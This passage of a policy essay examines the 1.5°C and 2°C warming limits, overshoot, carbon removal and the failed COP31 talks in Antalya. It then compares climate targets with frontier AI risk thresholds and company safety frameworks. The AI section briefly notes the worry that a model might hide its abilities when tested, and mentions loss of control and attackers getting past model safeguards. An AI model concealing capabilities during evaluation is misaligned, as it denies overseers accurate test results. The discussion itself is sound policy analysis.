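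There is little sign so far that missing 1.5°C has made governments abandon it. Clark found that the slogan in Antalya had changed from keeping 1.5°C alive to minimising overshoot, and that there was deep unease about how fast governments and companies had reversed green policies over the previous two years. Despair over the limit might have contributed to the reversals, but war and American politics explain them at least as well.

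### Too lax, or beside the point

Some scientists think a 2°C limit is too high. Kevin Anderson and Alice Bows argued in 2011 that, because estimates of harm had worsened, 2°C now marked the boundary between dangerous and extremely dangerous change. James Hansen, the American climate scientist, had called in 2008 for carbon dioxide to be brought back down to 350 ppm, below its level at the time. Rahmstorf agreed that the evidence supported a lower limit. In 2007 the IPCC estimated that the risk of losing the Greenland ice sheet began at 1.9°C, and in its next assessment it lowered that figure to 1°C.

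In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke repeats the German council's calculation with newer data on the Eem, the last warm period before the present one. The IPCC now estimates that the Eem was between 0.5°C and 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Pielke uses the low end, 0.5°C, adds the council's half-degree margin and concludes that the limit should be 1°C.

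He gets this result by choosing the bottom of the range. The top gives exactly 2°C, as the council found, and the middle gives 1.5°C. The newer data make 2°C look generous but don't show that it was a mistake. Pielke is right that the limit no longer follows from its original derivation, but states did not adopt it because of that derivation, and reopening the number whenever the data changed would make it useless for coordination. In 2014, Rahmstorf warned that a new debate about the goal could delay the Paris deal by years. Victor replied that he wanted Paris to settle emissions and money first and only begin work on better indicators.

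The objection that 2°C is too lax is strongest if the limit is meant to mark where wrongdoing begins, because islanders who lose their homes at 1.7°C would then have no grievance. The objection is much weaker if the limit is meant to guide effort. With emissions near their peak, a limit of 1°C and a limit of 2°C both require governments to cut emissions as fast as they can.

Bill Gates argued from the opposite side in a memo published in October 2025, before COP30. He accepted that climate change is serious, but argued that temperature is not the best measure of progress and that health and prosperity are the best defence for poor people. His argument is strongest for aid. Judged by temperature alone, a donor with a fixed budget does well to pay for a solar farm instead of vaccines, even though the solar farm may lower the global temperature by an amount too small to measure while children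 die of measles.

But most emission cuts do not compete with vaccines. A rich country that replaces its own coal plants is spending its electricity customers' money, and probably wouldn't otherwise send that money to clinics abroad. Poor people also suffer most from the warming the limit is meant to prevent. Gates's argument isn't much of a reason to drop the limit, but it is a good reason to refuse to spend health budgets on small emissions cuts and to fund adaptation, which Victor and Kennel also thought the limit had crowded out.

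### Whether the goal lowered projected warming

Supporters often point to the fall in projected warming. According to the draft cover decision in Antalya, the Paris Agreement "is working", because expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C in some earlier projections to around 2.6°C if governments fully implement their plans. Negotiators wrote this sentence, and it compares a forecast from the high end of the range with a figure that assumes every government keeps its promises.

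| Date of projection | Warming by 2100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before Paris | More than 4°C | "Some projections" |
| 2015 | 3°C to 5°C | The path the world was on |
| 2016 | 3°C to 3.5°C | The pledges made for Paris |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | Current policies |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | National plans, fully implemented |

Knutti and colleagues gave the 2015 range, Geden the 2016 one, and UNEP the figures for 2026. The warming implied by countries' pledges has fallen by 0.4°C to 0.9°C since Paris. The fall could be smaller, since others calculated at the time that the Paris pledges would lead to 2.7°C. The path the world is actually on has probably improved by more, but the 2015 range is too wide to tell by how much.

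At least three things lowered the projections, and they are hard to separate.

Some of the fall in projected warming comes from correcting old forecasts. The highest scenarios assumed an enormous expansion of coal, and Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that presenting such a scenario as business as usual was misleading. If nobody was going to burn that coal anyway, the Paris Agreement deserves no credit for keeping it in the ground.

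Cheaper technology explains another part. Schellnhuber and colleagues show that the price of solar modules had fallen by 86 per cent since 2000, and the cost of wind power by 35 per cent, before the Paris Agreement could have had any effect. Yet prices fell partly because governments subsidised early buyers. Germany, which paid for many of the early panels, was the first country to adopt 2°C as policy. Cheap solar power is partly a result of climate policy, and it also makes further climate policy easier to pass.

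Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) compared emissions across countries as they passed climate laws and found that the laws reduced emissions. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies and found that only a small minority had produced a large, sudden drop in emissions. Both studies test laws and policies, so neither can show whether a government would have acted without a temperature goal. That can't be tested directly, because there is no record of the same decade without the goal.

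The goal probably accounts for some of the improvement, but almost certainly not for the whole 1.4°C that the draft implies. It also did not prevent the warming projected under national plans from rising between 2025 and 2026, after the United States changed its policy.

### Net zero laws and the courts

The goal had a clearer effect on national law. Warming stops only when net carbon dioxide emissions reach about zero, so any temperature limit eventually requires net zero. The Paris Agreement explicitly calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Geden considers net zero the better target, but governments adopted it largely because of the temperature limit. Sweden and Hawaii chose 2045 as their target date, and Britain wrote 2050 into law in 2019. By November 2026, 80 parties had submitted long-term strategies for low emissions, according to the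 UNFCCC. These are still promises, and Geden notes that some earlier announcements only improved the reputations of those who made them.

Courts have been less willing to treat the goal as merely symbolic. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court considered a climate law that cited the Paris goal but left most of the difficult emissions cuts until after 2030. The judges used a national carbon budget derived from the goal to show how little later generations would have left to emit, and ruled the law partly unconstitutional. Parliament responded by moving the date for net zero from 2050 to 2045.

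The Dutch ruling on Bonaire shows that a court can hold a country to a temperature limit even if the limit is unattainable. By January 2026, few scientists still expected warming to stop below 1.5°C. The court still judged the Netherlands against that limit because it was deciding whether the country was doing its share.

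## Overshoot: what becomes of a limit that will be crossed

Governments have a harder problem than the courts, since they must decide what the 1.5°C limit requires of them once warming has passed it. Most have decided that the world should exceed the limit by as little as possible and then bring warming back below it.

### Exceedance, overshoot, peak and return

Exceedance means that warming is above the limit. Overshoot means that warming rises above the limit, reaches a peak, and later returns to the limit. People often call any warming beyond 1.5°C an overshoot. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a climate scientist at the research institute IIASA, objected to this usage at a conference in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Overshoot* quotes him as saying that overshoot "is not any pathway that exceeds 1.5C", because the temperature has to come back down.

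The distinction between an exceedance and an overshoot matters because nobody can tell which is occurring while warming is still above the limit. If warming stands at 1.75°C in 2050, measurements will show that it has exceeded 1.5°C, but it will count as an overshoot only if temperatures fall back below the limit in later decades.

UN officials want the overshoot to be as small and as short as possible, but these aims can conflict. Suppose warming passes 1.5°C in 2030. On one path it peaks at 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C in 2100, and on another it peaks at 1.7°C and returns in 2150. If the temperature rises and falls in straight lines, the first path adds up to ½ × 70 × 0.3, or 10.5 degree-years above the limit, and the second to ½ × 120 × 0.2, or 12. The second path would be better for a reef that one very hot summer could kill, while the first might be better for an ice sheet that melts slowly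 for as long as it is too warm.

### How the UN came to admit it

In 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called 1.5°C "still just about possible", according to SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on "Inevitable" Overshoot of 1.5°C*. In November 2025 he said the task was to "make any overshoot as small and as short as possible", as Dawn reported in *World on track to dangerous warming, says UN*. Later that month, at COP30 in Belém, governments resolved "to limit both the magnitude and the duration of any temperature overshoot", in a passage quoted by the COP Universities Alliance.

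UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot* on 2 September 2026. It was the first UN report to treat staying below 1.5°C as impossible rather than unlikely. The report recommends a path of "overshoot, peak and decline", which it describes as "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway" but "simply the best remaining option" (quoted in Eos).

In the September report's most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C. According to Argus Media, this would require every country to carry out its climate plan and meet its net-zero target. Seven weeks later, in October, UNEP's Emissions Gap Report projected 2.1°C in 2100 from the same promises. The September report also projected less warming under current policies, 2.6°C compared with 2.8°C, according to *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (Borenstein, 2026). The two reports probably used different data or different odds. In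 the Emissions Gap Report, a peak of 1.7°C to 1.8°C requires much deeper cuts than governments have promised, so it is safer to treat 1.8°C as the result of an exceptional effort.

The October report describes that effort in its "lowest possible" overshoot scenario. The cuts are relative to 2025 emissions, in UNEP's own text as reprinted by Desdemona Despair:

| Year | Cut in the scenario | Cut if countries carry out their new plans |
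|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |
| 2040 | 69% | not given |

Emissions would have to fall by an average of 5.7 per cent a year between 2025 and 2035, according to ETV Bharat's *World Must Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions 45% By 2035* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP gave a figure of 55 per cent by 2035, but the two cuts are not comparable because UNEP's was relative to 2019 and came from an older scenario.

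"Lowest possible" involves some judgement. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on UNEP's reports, explains in a thread (Rogelj, 2026) that the scenario minimises the overshoot within set limits on what is feasible and sustainable. Modellers who set looser limits would get a lower peak.

The new scenario also reduced the emissions gap. Countries' plans for 2035 fall 16 billion tonnes short of the cuts in the new scenario, compared with 25 billion under the old 1.5°C scenario. The 9 billion tonne difference comes from UNEP's change of scenario, as it acknowledges in the caption to its chart. UNEP had a good reason for the change, since the old scenario assumed cuts from 2020 that never happened. But if governments miss the new path too, the next "lowest possible" scenario will have to start from higher emissions again, and the gap may again look smaller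 than it would have against the previous scenario.

### The carbon to be taken back

To bring the temperature down after reaching net zero, people have to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in. UNEP estimated in its October report that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, or roughly eight years of current emissions, according to the Mail & Guardian.

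Removing 320 billion tonnes would lower the temperature by about 0.14°C at the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, and by less if some of the removals only cancelled out continuing emissions. This looks too small for a fall from 1.7°C or 1.8°C to 1.5°C. Part of the explanation is that UNEP gives different odds for the peak and for the return to 1.5°C. The scenario has a 66 per cent chance of keeping the peak within 1.7°C to 1.8°C but, even if every government did what it requires, only about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. At even odds the peak would be somewhat lower, and cuts in methane, which breaks down within decades, could account for more of the fall.

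Five more years of delay, with emissions at the current level, would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. That tonnage is more than 60 per cent of what the removals are supposed to take out over the whole century.

People remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere a year, and would have to remove 8.75 billion a year by 2050 for a chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100, according to a study covered by Carbon Brief. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the same study, compares national pledges for removal with scenarios that meet the Paris goal. The pledges fall short by 0.3 billion tonnes a year in 2030 and 5.2 billion in 2050.

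Planting trees would do little to reverse an overshoot. UNEP estimates that even if fossil fuel emissions and deforestation stopped today, a century of planting and better forest management would lower the temperature by only a tenth of a degree. Glen Peters, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, points out that new forests would compete with farming for land and could burn. Carbon can instead be stored underground, but according to Eos, only 12 projects have so far succeeded in taking it from the air and burying it. UNEP also warns that merely holding emissions at net zero could fill the estimated storage space in sedimentary rock by 2200.

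According to UNEP, returning to 1.5°C this century becomes increasingly difficult if warming peaks above about 1.8°C, because even under optimistic assumptions, carbon removal would lower the temperature by only a few tenths of a degree. A higher peak would require more removal and also make it harder, because warming weakens some of the natural processes that absorb carbon.

### What comes back and what does not

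The global average temperature could return to 1.5°C after an overshoot without undoing the damage. Similarly, repairing a freezer that failed overnight will bring it back to minus 18°C, but the fish inside will still be spoiled.

Heatwaves should mostly become less severe as the average temperature falls. Coral reefs are much less likely to recover. A peak of 1.8°C is probably beyond the threshold for losing them, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Global warming will exceed 1.5°C target, UN warns*, and cooler water cannot bring back an extinct species. Lower temperatures would also slow the later rise in sea level, but because ice sheets take thousands of years to build up, the water already added would stay for many generations.

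In key messages translated in Ekois' *Новый доклад ЮНЕП* (2026), UNEP acknowledges that many communities would face irreversible losses even if temperatures later fell back below the limit. An atoll abandoned in 2070, for example, would gain little from a return in 2100. UNEP also asks how other countries should respect the sovereignty of island states whose territory may disappear entirely.

In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Schleussner and colleagues agreed that a falling temperature would carry less long-term risk than one that merely stopped rising, including for sea level. But they doubted that the fall could be relied on, because the climate might respond to emissions more strongly than expected and warming might continue after net zero. To guard against this, the world would need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes more carbon dioxide,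 which might not be practical. They concluded that only fast emissions cuts in the near term reliably reduce the risk.

Andy Reisinger and colleagues reviewed the concept of overshoot in 2025. According to the University of Exeter, they asked what it now means to "keep 1.5°C alive", and whether exceeding the level and returning to it by a given date could count. Reisinger, who was also a lead author of UNEP's September report, calls 1.5°C "not a magic number" and says that a world at 1.5°C would not be safe either.

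This caution is a reason to keep the peak low, but it does not weaken the case for returning below the limit. UNEP describes a world that does return as "not a safe world, but safer than remaining above". Carrier Management (2026) quotes Debra Roberts, a co-author of the report, as saying that countries' ambition will determine whether the overshoot "lasts for decades or lasts for millennia".

### Whether the limit still stands

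UNEP says that the 1.5°C goal has not changed and that the world must now approach it "from above", in the words of its director, Inger Andersen. The island states and the European Union also want to keep the limit. Guterres said in October that "overshoot is not surrender", according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). The same day, the UN's own information office for western Europe published a page, UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), with a headline calling the goal "no longer viable", so the public's confusion is understandable.

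Some of the limit's strongest defenders dislike the language of managing an overshoot. In Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Bill Hare, who advised the islands on 1.5°C, complains that UNEP describes the problem well but not how to solve it. Climate Analytics also objects that UNEP's report mentions a fossil fuel phase-out only once, in passing, and sidelines studies in which the highest possible ambition halts warming by mid-century and brings it well below 1.5°C by 2100. The environmental lawyers at CIEL (2026) say that managing overshoot "is not a strategy" and that governments have a legal duty to phase out fossil fuels instead of gambling on carbon removal.

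The promise of returning to 1.5°C later does give a minister an excuse to approve a gas field now. UNEP insists that removals must add to emissions cuts, not replace them, but a minister can cite its call for removals and ignore that condition. Refusing to discuss a return would not help, because it would leave governments with no goal between 1.5°C, which they are about to miss, and 2°C.

Others doubt that a return is realistic. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford University, told the Associated Press that overshoot scenarios require the world to stop a runaway train quickly and back it up. He thought this was the best hope but "absolutely not" likely. Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter was a little more hopeful, calling it "extremely ambitious" but not utopian. If a return proves unrealistic, governments could fall back on "well below 2°C", which is still in the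 treaty, or on measures they control more directly, such as net-zero dates.

The choice of limit has practical consequences well before 2100. Falling back from 1.5°C to 2°C would reduce the shortfall in countries' planned emissions cuts for 2035 from 16 billion tonnes to 6 billion without any additional cuts. It would also suggest that a limit will be loosened if countries miss it.

On balance, keeping 1.5°C as the level to return to seems better than dropping it, provided that governments also set a ceiling for peak warming. UNEP's range of 1.7°C to 1.8°C could serve as that ceiling and would put a number on "well below 2°C", which has lacked one since the Paris Agreement. A date for returning to 1.5°C is less useful because everyone who signed up to it would have retired by then.

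### Who owes the removals

No country has agreed to remove a specific share of the 320 billion tonnes. UNEP's key messages say that countries with greater historical responsibility should act fastest and most ambitiously, and that the present generation should not leave the work to the next, but they don't propose specific shares.

Suppose a country caused a fifth of all past emissions. Its proportional share would be 64 billion tonnes, which would cost $6.4 trillion at an illustrative price of $100 a tonne. The country would probably reply that earlier generations did not know how coal affected the climate, and ask to count emissions only from 1990. A newer industrial power would prefer to count from 1850. Other possible rules would charge countries according to their ability to pay or their emissions after the world crosses 1.5°C.

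The dispute over who should remove carbon resembles the one over who should cut emissions, but countries have less incentive to settle it. Burying carbon gives a country only its small share of a cooler planet, without the electricity it would get from building solar farms. Wealthy countries might also pay for forests in poor ones, which would put the burden on land that other people farm. Most of the removal would come after 2050, so the people with the strongest interest in a fair division cannot yet vote or have not been born.

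### The option UNEP left out

*Limiting Overshoot* does not mention reflecting sunlight. In the most discussed version, aircraft would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. According to SRM360, a website devoted to the subject, there is "little question" that this could lower the global average temperature. Supporters think it could reduce peak warming while emissions fell and carbon removal slowly grew.

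UNEP had published a working paper in May 2026 whose subtitle said that the evidence does not support the method "as a viable climate solution", and had also called for more research in it. Janos Pasztor, who used to run an initiative on governing such technologies, replied that nobody promotes it as a solution and that at best it could supplement emissions cuts and removals. Michael Thompson, whose organisation works for public deliberation on the subject, wrote that "silence in an assessment is itself consequential" because it affects how an option develops and who shapes it.

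Thompson has a point. UNEP discussed carbon removal at length despite the danger that governments would use it as an excuse, and it could have discussed sunlight reflection with the same warnings. But the objections to reflecting sunlight are serious. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep making the oceans more acidic, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years. One powerful state could also change the weather of countries that had never agreed to the spraying. Governments could technically meet a limit expressed only as a temperature by reflecting sunlight, without removing any carbon. The IPCC will assess the method in its next main reports.

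### Antalya, November 2026

COP31 was the first COP after UNEP's announcement. Halfway through, some countries wanted the final text to affirm 1.5°C as the "right goal", according to a summary by Australia, which chaired the negotiations. There was also a push for wording about returning to 1.5°C "as soon as possible". Surangel Whipps Jr, the president of Palau, said the limit was not "an abstract target" but concerned his country's food, economy and sovereignty.

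The Straits Times also reported that others, including the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, saw a chance to drop 1.5°C. Its sources were unnamed observers of closed meetings, so this is weaker evidence than a public statement. Jasper Inventor of Greenpeace gave a more sympathetic explanation for some developing countries' reluctance, saying they feared that a stronger reference to 1.5°C would bring more pressure to cut emissions without more money.

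By the end of the talks, the draft Antalya pact reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal. It acknowledged that warming would exceed that level in the coming years and that governments needed to limit the size and length of the overshoot. Down To Earth reports that it also welcomed efforts to expand carbon removal, as long as these complemented deep emissions cuts and did not delay them. The draft also called for capturing billions of tonnes of carbon by 2035. Much of this would be captured at factory and power station chimneys, which prevents new emissions but doesn't remove carbon already in the air.

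The pact failed because its final draft didn't repeat the agreement governments had made in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. The EU said that it could not endorse such a text and that the emphasis on carbon capture gave the impression that technology could replace emissions cuts. It also rejected the argument that reaching consensus justified a weak result. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries turned the pact down in the final hours.

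Chatterjee and Kung, relying largely on unnamed sources, describe the last night from the other side. On the evening of 21 November, the EU and some island states and least developed countries told the presidency they would reject any outcome without a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels. The EU reportedly claimed the support of 130 countries and used a "threatening tone" with one of them. Negotiators from several developing-country groups, including other island states, then asked the Australians to keep out anything that lacked consensus. One delegate called the EU hypocritical because European countries were still buying African gas.

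Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support the roadmap. The Convention has only 198 parties, so the two totals cannot both be right, and there was no vote. The accounts also mix two demands. Repeating the Dubai promise would have committed governments to nothing new, but opponents had a better reason to refuse the roadmap, a voluntary Brazilian initiative that governments had already failed to agree on in Belém.

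Many developing countries said in the closing session on 22 November that they would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. But Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, urged governments to reject it and accused rich countries of obstructing progress on money for adaptation.

None of these accounts attributes the collapse to the sentences on overshoot. Those sentences lapsed with the rest of the draft, so governments' latest joint promise is still the one they made in Belém a year earlier, to limit the size and length of any overshoot.

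## What carries over to a tolerable level of frontier AI risk

Governments have agreed on two limits for warming but none for the risk from frontier AI. The companies that build the most capable models set their own limits, under promises they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### The Seoul promises

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider severe risks "intolerable" unless it took steps to reduce them. According to a UK government press release, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below these thresholds. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments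 "as appropriate".

Governments promised less. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union committed to cooperation and dialogue in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (reproduced by the Australian government, 2024). Ministers from a larger group, 27 countries and the EU according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), said they intended to identify thresholds beyond which the risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They gave no number, and states have not agreed on one since.

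### What a threshold can measure

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The number of calculations used to train a model | 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act | Only loosely related to danger |
| Capability | What a model can do | Giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Leaves out who would use the model and how well society could cope |
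| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | A maximum rise in the chance of a given loss | Very hard to estimate |

More computing power usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, much as emissions raise temperatures and higher temperatures cause damage. Governments set the climate limit at the middle step, temperature, and AI companies have mostly set theirs at capability, also the middle step, for similar reasons. Computing power and emissions are easy to measure but lead to harm only indirectly. The harm itself is what people care about, but it is much harder to predict.

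Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would create that much risk, and base most of their decisions on tests for those capabilities. They think regulators have more right than companies to choose the level of risk.

Suppose a government decides that AI may add no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Experts could split such an attack into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and estimate the chance of success at each. If ten groups try every year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all five stages, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1 per cent. A model that doubled the groups' chances at one stage would raise this to about 2 per cent, an increase just within the limit. A model that doubled them at two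 stages would raise it to about 4 per cent, so the government could set the capability threshold above the first model's level and below the second's.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. If each of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 32. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. They also warn that a company facing a strict limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Climate modellers had nothing to sell, but they still kept 1.5°C looking attainable by assuming more and more carbon removal.

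In 2024, companies mostly took a cruder approach, asking whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and not how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if nobody with bad intentions could get hold of the model, or too lax if many such people could.

### Another undefined word

The word "intolerable" in the Seoul commitments let companies with different products, home governments and views of the risk sign the same text, just as "dangerous" did for governments in the 1992 Convention. "Intolerable" is a slightly better word because it raises the question of who decides what is tolerable, which in Seoul was each company.

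Some companies have since defined the harm they want to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But none of the 12 companies in the study combined severity with probability to say how much risk it would accept. A complete limit needs both. Governments also left the probability out when they set the 2°C limit. Scientists filled that gap by using a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, but nobody has supplied a similar convention for AI.

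Hardly any of the companies described asking outsiders how much risk would be acceptable, either. Experts who met at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 agreed that how much risk to accept is a value judgement. In the OECD's account of the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they warn that a numerical threshold can hide how much judgement went into it.

Even experienced regulators make very different judgements. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of one in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is one in 100 billion. The activities differ, but probably not by enough to explain a 100,000-fold gap between two rich European countries.

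### Company frameworks and national climate plans

A company's safety framework resembles a country's NDC in that the company writes it, publishes it and can revise it. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. A company that copied the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

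Frameworks can also become weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports that the new framework is nonbinding and that Anthropic says the framework can and will change.

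The reason Anthropic gave reflects a difference between AI and climate policy. If one country closes a coal plant, the world warms slightly less, whatever other countries do. But if one company declines to build a dangerous model and a competitor builds it six months later, the first company has only delayed the risk by six months. The delay may be useful, but a company that stops alone gives up a lot for a benefit that others can quickly cancel. A promise to pause is therefore even less stable than a promise to cut emissions, unless the main competitors make it together.

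The two systems also fail in different ways. Countries in the Paris Agreement share a limit but have not agreed how to divide it, whereas frontier AI companies set their own limits without a common one. UNEP can add up the NDCs and show that they would lead to 2.6°C. Nobody can add up the AI frameworks, because they do not state a quantity of risk. If 12 companies each accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 800 per year. American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem by replacing separate risk limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

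Another weakness is the lack of a fixed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how developers increasingly judge a new model by the risk it adds to what already exists, such as their own last model or a competitor's. Suppose every new model may carry 10 per cent more risk than the one before. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high, though no company has broken its rule. Global warming does not have this problem, because scientists measure every year against the period from 1850 to 1900. An agreement on AI risk would need a similarly fixed starting point.

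Company frameworks are now more enforceable than NDCs in one respect. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less. The EU's code of practice for AI developers goes a little further by asking companies to build a safety margin into their thresholds, but many leave the margin out.

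### States without a developer

Most states are in the islands' position because they would suffer from a serious AI accident or attack but have no say in the decision to train or release a model. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one ground for accepting a risk. Taken literally, that would rule out every frontier model, just as an atoll's veto would have ruled out all carbon dioxide emissions. Giving the affected states a real say in setting the limit would be more workable.

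The islands could press that demand because they belonged to a forum that decides by consensus. There is no such forum for AI. When the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit, the other countries issued it without them. That is workable for a statement of principles, but a limit would be useless without the United States, which has most of the companies it would apply to.

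The newest channels don't fill the gap. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a "super intelligence" dialogue, with a further exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Their agreement matters most, but no other country takes part. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every state can speak, but speaking there does not stop a company from releasing a model.

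States without AI developers have other sources of leverage. One is access to their market. The EU can set conditions for selling AI there, even though none of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied is based in the EU. A small country can't do this alone. Some states also make equipment or materials that AI chips depend on. International law may be a third source, because the duty to prevent harm across borders, which the International Court of Justice relied on in its climate opinion, isn't specific to greenhouse gases. But getting that opinion took six years, and most governments have largely ignored it.

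Dependence works in the other direction. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and lifted the restrictions at the end of June. A government whose hospitals or banks rely on American models may hesitate to annoy the United States, which can cut off access.

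For the worst AI risks, however, the divide between those who cause the danger and those who bear it is narrower than in climate policy. A rich country with high emissions can build sea walls, but it could not shield its own citizens from an AI catastrophe that threatened everyone. Its government therefore has a selfish reason to want a limit on AI risk, if it believes the danger is real.

### No thermometer

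Scientists can measure global warming to within a fraction of a degree, but they have no equivalent measurement for AI. One of the best-known measures comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the measure is weakest for the most capable models, which are the ones a limit would target.

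A better instrument would still measure capability, not danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer exam questions about viruses correctly and still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial in which non-experts attempt a task with and without the model.

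Test results also vary with the wording of the questions. Stelling and colleagues mention the worry that a model might hide what it can do when tested, whereas measuring the atmosphere does not change how it behaves.

Temperature also had the advantage that one number could represent droughts, floods and dying reefs. AI risks range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to people losing control of the systems, and they don't necessarily rise together. A model could be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at biology, so a single number for AI risk would probably hide more than 2°C does. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies assess such risks one by one and rarely explain how to combine them, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a model.

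### Fewer actors, faster change and no way back

Some differences make AI look easier to govern than emissions. Nearly everyone on Earth causes some emissions, whereas a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen states matter for frontier AI. Governments could in principle include all the important parties in one negotiation, and could not fairly blame the result on there being too many of them.

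The climate regime's review cycles are too slow for frontier AI. Countries submit new NDCs every five years, and the IPCC takes several years to complete an assessment. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise compute thresholds as often as "every couple of months". A body that worked at the COP's pace would be setting limits for models that companies had already replaced.

AI risk also depends on people who are trying to cause harm, whereas few people set out to warm the planet. A criminal can look for a question that gets past a model's safeguards, so the danger from a given model changes with the number and skill of its attackers. Neither companies nor governments can estimate this risk well alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know most about what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

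The most serious difference is that an AI catastrophe may be irreversible. Warming can pass 1.5°C and come back down, though with much damage on the way. Some experts think that losing control of advanced AI could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote from an international scientific report. Others dismiss this, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "complete B.S." If the first group is right, the idea of overshoot does not apply to AI, because humanity could not recover from extinction.

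A limit for that kind of harm has to be a probability, and governments have to choose it before anything goes wrong. They could not use the one-in-three chance of failure that climate scenarios allow. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

But a country can recover from many AI harms, such as fraud or a cyberattack on a power grid, and can tighten the rules afterwards. The defence line carries over well to these harms, since it means governments should reduce damage even below the limit. Safety regulators also have a partial answer to where to stop. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.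 Critics call this rule vague, but a regulator can test compliance with it, unlike a promise to do as much as possible.

### Aviation's one in a billion

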